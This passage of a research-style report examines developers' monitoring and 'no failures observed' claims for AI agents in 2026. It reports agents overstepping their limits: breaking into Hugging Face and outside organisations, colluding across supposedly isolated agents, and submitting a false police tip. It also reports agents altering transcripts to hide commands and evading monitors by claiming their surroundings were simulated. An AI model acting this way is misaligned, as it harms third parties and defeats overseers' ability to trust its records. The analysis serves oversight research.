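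The estimates also depend on the assumed distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble those in the test, though attackers change their queries when they fail. Williams and colleagues found that replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. In RareTrap, Eshra and colleagues changed the surrogate model that generates the prompts, and some estimates changed by a factor of more than 50. They present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

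Checking the rarest estimates is the hardest part. To measure a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10% by ordinary sampling, Yang and colleagues calculate, a researcher would need around 100 billion replies. Researchers have therefore tested their methods on events that are less rare, or whose probability they can work out in another way:

| Work | Event | Among the rarest rates checked | How the researchers knew the true rate |
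|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | A fixed dangerous answer | The riskiest query in 90,000 | They calculated the answer's probability for every query |
| Williams and colleagues | Misbehaviour in 20 categories | Less than 1 reply in 100,000 | They graded real conversations after release |
| Kim and colleagues | A wrong answer in maths | About 1 problem in 10,000 | They stored 16 to 40 answers to each problem and resampled them |
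| Liu and colleagues | A toxic story | About 1 reply in 80,000 | They sampled about a million replies, which contained about 13 cases |
| Parulekar and Liu | A particular next word | About 1 prompt in a billion | They used Wu and Hilton's results from 4.3 billion random prompts |
| Yang and colleagues | A particular word in the reply | About 1 reply in a billion | They added up the model's probabilities for that word at each step |

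The two checks that cover rates as low as one in a billion both concern single words. A one-in-a-billion word appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the "true" rate could easily be wrong by half. Yang and colleagues could calculate their true rates to within about 1%, but only because a model computes a probability for every possible next word. It does not compute the probability that a series of actions will destroy a customer's data.

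A developer can test an estimation method on a milder behaviour that is common enough to count, then argue that the method is equally accurate for the dangerous one. A manufacturer makes the same argument when it tests its search for serious dosing errors on minor ones. The argument is reasonable if the dangerous behaviour is a more extreme form of the mild one, such as a reply of 20,000 tokens instead of 2,000. It is much weaker for a model that behaves normally until a rare trigger appears, because the mild cases may have a different cause.

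## How have AI developers' reports of no observed failures held up?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each searched millions of *transcripts* of their AI agents' work for serious misbehaviour. A transcript normally contains an agent's instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. OpenAI reported no cases in its most serious category. Anthropic reported three incidents, then a fourth, then a group of milder ones. Each company's claims can now be compared with what later came to light.

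### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. These agents can read the code behind some of the company's safeguards and could try to change it. A model based on GPT-5.4 reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends and passes suspicious ones to people. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious misbehaviour such as *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by staff.

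OpenAI had seen no alerts from its monitor. If there were 30 million sessions and the monitor would have detected every serious case, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be one in 10 million sessions. But OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real use. If the monitor detected only 10% of serious cases, the bound would be one in a million sessions, and a single case of scheming would have had a 90% chance of going unflagged.

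OpenAI had two partial checks on the monitor's sensitivity. The monitor had flagged every session that employees separately reported, but employees are least likely to notice an agent that is hiding something. It also got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI acknowledged that this test was easier than real use in several ways.

Less than 0.1% of the 30 million sessions went unmonitored, mainly in custom or local set-ups. That could still be almost 30,000 sessions, and agents in unusual set-ups may fail in ways that other agents do not.

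### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had tried to seal off the test environment from the internet. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored.

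The break-in does not refute the March claim, because it happened almost four months later and during tests of research models instead of everyday coding. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's monitors did not run on these tests. OpenAI had not claimed that the March figures described its agents in general, and anyone who read them that way would have been badly misled.

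The coding sessions also rarely involved the conditions behind the break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to reason than its customers get, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join in. Tens of millions of ordinary coding sessions therefore provide little evidence of what an agent will do after days of failing at an impossible task.

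In March, OpenAI put the unmonitored share of traffic below 0.1%, but its August account says the company had monitored "a significant majority" of internal coding use. Both can be true if the March percentage left out some kinds of use. A bound on the failure rate applies only to monitored sessions, so a developer who publishes a coverage percentage needs to say which kinds of use the total includes.

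#### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI's technical report shows how much its staff had seen before the break-in. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which investigators traced to agents taking the ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using to communicate. Staff repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July.

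The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July and linked it to the intrusion a day later. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know about the message board in early July. If someone had asked them then whether isolated agents were communicating, they could have answered in good faith that they knew of no such case.

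OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company improved its monitoring during the investigation specifically for the behaviour it had found. A monitor adjusted to catch a known incident may do worse on the next one.

#### Agents that altered their own records

METR's researchers worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. In roughly 7% of those they evaluated, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. All the alterations METR saw were small.

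Even small alterations matter, because both companies' searches depend on transcripts, and these agents altered theirs to hide the behaviour a search would look for. Records that agents cannot change, such as network logs kept on a separate system, would provide a check on the transcripts.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of these runs Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

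In each case Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But an outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment, and a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. In the incident that Anthropic then considered the most serious, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data.

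Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Estimating how often Claude attacks real systems when it can requires dividing instead by the number of runs that actually had an open connection, which may be far smaller.

Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic had relied on complaints, it could truthfully have said it had no reports of either break-in.

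#### The fourth incident

The July announcement dated the earliest incidents to April. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs with internet access that their search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its assigned target and tried to give up, but a flaw in the test prevented it from stopping. It then broke into an outside organisation's system and read personal information about someone connected with that organisation.

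Anthropic explained in September that it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The July statement about 141,006 runs was still accurate, but it was a mistake to treat them as all the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth incident was not in those records, so even a reader who recognised every break-in would not have found it there.

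### What the second search can show

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. The transcripts included training records and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial search for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

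Finding four known incidents again is a test of the search, but a small one. If the search had the same chance of finding each incident, independently of the others, the results would be:

| Search sensitivity | Chance of finding all four known incidents | Chance of missing one further incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 50% |

At 95% confidence, the result rules out only sensitivities below about 0.47. The four incidents involved seven runs, and counting each run separately would raise the limit to 0.65. But four of the runs attacked the same company during the same test, so a search that found one would probably have found the others.

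Even 0.47 may be too favourable, because the known incidents were probably easier to find than unknown ones. All four happened in the same kind of test, built by the same partner and connected to the internet by mistake. The people who designed the second search knew what these incidents looked like. An AI search had originally found three of them, so they were a kind of incident such a search can recognise. The first stage could also have discarded an incident that left no sign of internet access, such as damage to one of Anthropic's internal systems.

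The result shows that the new search covered the records missing from the first one, and that its first stage kept the known incidents. Anthropic could learn more by having people who do not know how the search works alter transcripts to show other kinds of serious failure, then planting those transcripts among the records to be searched.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests how an AI reviewer could miss a case. The company ran one of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. In the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic now considers the most worrying, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The second search did find this incident, but it might have missed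 one with a more persuasive transcript.

The total of four also excludes a known incident, which Anthropic plans to assess separately. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. A developer's search of its own records can easily miss what its models did while someone else was running them.

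#### A different explanation of the same incidents

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test environment rather than the model's behaviour. Its reason was that Claude seemed to believe the systems it attacked were part of the exercise.

By September the company had changed its mind. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless about possible harm. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript and made the signs of a real internet clearer. The model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

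The research model had seemed more reassuring because it stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic cited this in July as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers restarted that model too, it usually continued the attack, so the original result may have been luck.

The explanation affects what anyone can infer about the future. If the open connection was the only problem, Anthropic can remove most of the risk by closing it. If the models also tend to explain away warning signs, the same thing could happen elsewhere. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. The newer models took harmful actions only when they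 said that the situation was fake, which was true.

None of Anthropic's tests before release had revealed how serious the problem was. The company had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and also gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

### Milder failures on real websites

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had mostly left out evaluations. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It reported finding no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sealed test environments to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find configuration mistakes that models had exploited, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

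In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had misused real websites, including some that belong to US federal, state and local agencies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms and bypassed restrictions on data. In most cases, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

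In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it reached a police page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It submitted a tip claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page described no suspect. This happened on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police department's system had marked the tip as spam. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

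These cases do not contradict what Anthropic claimed in August and September. Claude had reached the websites without breaking out of a sealed environment, and Anthropic considers the cases much less serious than the four break-ins. But whoever sets the threshold for severity also decides whether a search has found anything. Anthropic fairly describes the real-world impact as minimal, but in the homicide case a spam filter limited the harm. If the police had believed the tip, the same model behaviour could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

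Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic found these cases in the transcript review it had begun in July. The White House said Anthropic had assured it that the activity had stopped and that nothing similar was going on. In early September the company could have given the same assurance in good faith, because it did not yet know about the tip.

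### Eleven months without a log

Anthropic also found a gap in its protection against biological weapons. It runs *classifiers*, programs that recognise and block requests for help with making such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these had no effect on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's account from its August 2026 risk report.

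A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing the classifiers flagged reached a reviewer. Anyone who checked for alerts during those eleven months would have found none, whatever the contractors had asked. Because the search had zero sensitivity, the lack of alerts can't be used to bound the rate of misuse.

Anthropic still had the conversations and later used Claude Sonnet 5 to read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and about 378 came from *red-teaming*, in which people try to get dangerous answers so that the developer can fix the problem. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

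This is much better evidence than the missing alerts, but its weakest part is the red-teaming. Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job. Staff found no misuse in a random 30 of the 378, though they could have read the other 348 as well. From that sample, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 35 of the 378 contained misuse they would have recognised.

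Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover these platforms. The company has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. That is a sensible inference, because the gap lasted eleven months, which is evidence that the company does not find such gaps reliably.

### How "not observed" becomes "very low"

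Anthropic's risk reports also rate the chance that a model will contribute substantially to a catastrophe through its own actions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged this risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview again rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier models.

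No such catastrophe has occurred, but the reports also rely on other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) draws on experience with earlier models, on what training rewards, and on pre-release tests that found no dangerous hidden goals. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains how the company combines such evidence. It divides misalignment into kinds by whether anyone has seen examples, how many different inputs trigger it, and how severe it is. The probability is high for kinds that people have already seen and low for most others, where the estimate is based on arguments rather than counts.

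According to the analysis, the most important argument is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide from their developers. The value of a "not observed" report depends on this, because a model that could hide a dangerous goal would probably pass the tests anyway.

When Anthropic rated Opus 4.6, nobody at the company knew that an early version of the model had already broken into an outside system. The assessment therefore lacked a significant piece of evidence, and leaving it out could only make the model look safer. The break-in does not prove the rating wrong, since it was far from a catastrophe and the released model had more training.

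In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. It added that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the new rating reflected uncertainty. Senior staff disagreed about the change, according to a review by Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given access to internal messages and documents. The model wrote that the draft was largely faithful, but that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported.

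The higher rating seems justified even if every argument still stands. By then Anthropic knew that its models had broken into three organisations and that months had passed before anyone noticed. The fact that it had not observed serious misbehaviour earlier was therefore weaker evidence than it had thought. Because "very low" and "low" have no numbers attached, an outsider cannot tell from the rating how much weaker, or calculate whether three incidents should move a model from one to the other.

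### Who else can look?

METR has reviewed some of these claims and has not always agreed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that this part of the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". The section concerned the danger of AI speeding up research, and METR had seen some non-public material. Since the summer, outside organisations have also gained access to the records of incidents:

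| Arrangement | What outsiders can examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review at OpenAI, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, during six days on site | OpenAI chose the dates and topics, and could remove non-public information |
| METR's investigation at Anthropic, announced in September 2026 | Transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and staff, who may share confidential information | Eight weeks at first, longer if both sides agree |
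| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced in November 2026 | Matters within a scope agreed with each of four organisations | OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays |

At OpenAI, METR could not examine the earlier events in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, or how the company had handled the warnings. METR's three investigators had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also knew that their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI twice invited them back after they raised questions, the second time to supply a more complete set of transcripts. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

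#### Voluntary searches or compulsory ones

Developers can point out that their own searches found incidents that the victims had missed. Anthropic took only two days in July to find the first three. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, assuming it is not leaving out the worst. Anthropic released a lightly edited transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but withheld others because publishing them in full could expose weaknesses in the victims' systems.

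Harsh treatment might also discourage companies from searching or from inviting outside investigators. METR's researchers write that they were aware of this risk and that it influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who worries about being invited back has a reason to be gentle, which is a drawback of depending on a company's goodwill.

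A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong copy of METR's report, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, and a law to compel this after serious incidents if companies refuse. An AI expert interviewed by Reuters suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. This suspicion is plausible after the events of 2026, but it is not evidence of any particular incident.

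According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's list of what an investigator needs to establish includes which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

The discovery of the fourth incident supports the critics' view. Anthropic's staff found it because they had to assemble a complete set of records for someone else. Giving investigators confidential access to the logs would also address most of the concern about victims, since investigators can check a search without publishing what they read.

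#### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

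The California law might not require developers to report many of the incidents of 2026. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model if somebody is injured or killed, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that altered their transcripts might qualify, but a company could argue that the added risk was too small.

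The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the research model that carried out most of the breach, because OpenAI used it only internally. In October 2026, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify the people and organisations affected by such incidents.

A reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of an incident. For Anthropic's January break-in, even a short deadline would not have started until August. A developer that searches thoroughly will therefore have more to report than one that hardly looks. The Arizona court saw a similar problem in *Jones v. Pak-Mor*, where the old rule had left manufacturers better off not knowing about accidents. A duty to report incidents would work better alongside a duty to search for them, with an outside body checking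 how many the search would miss.
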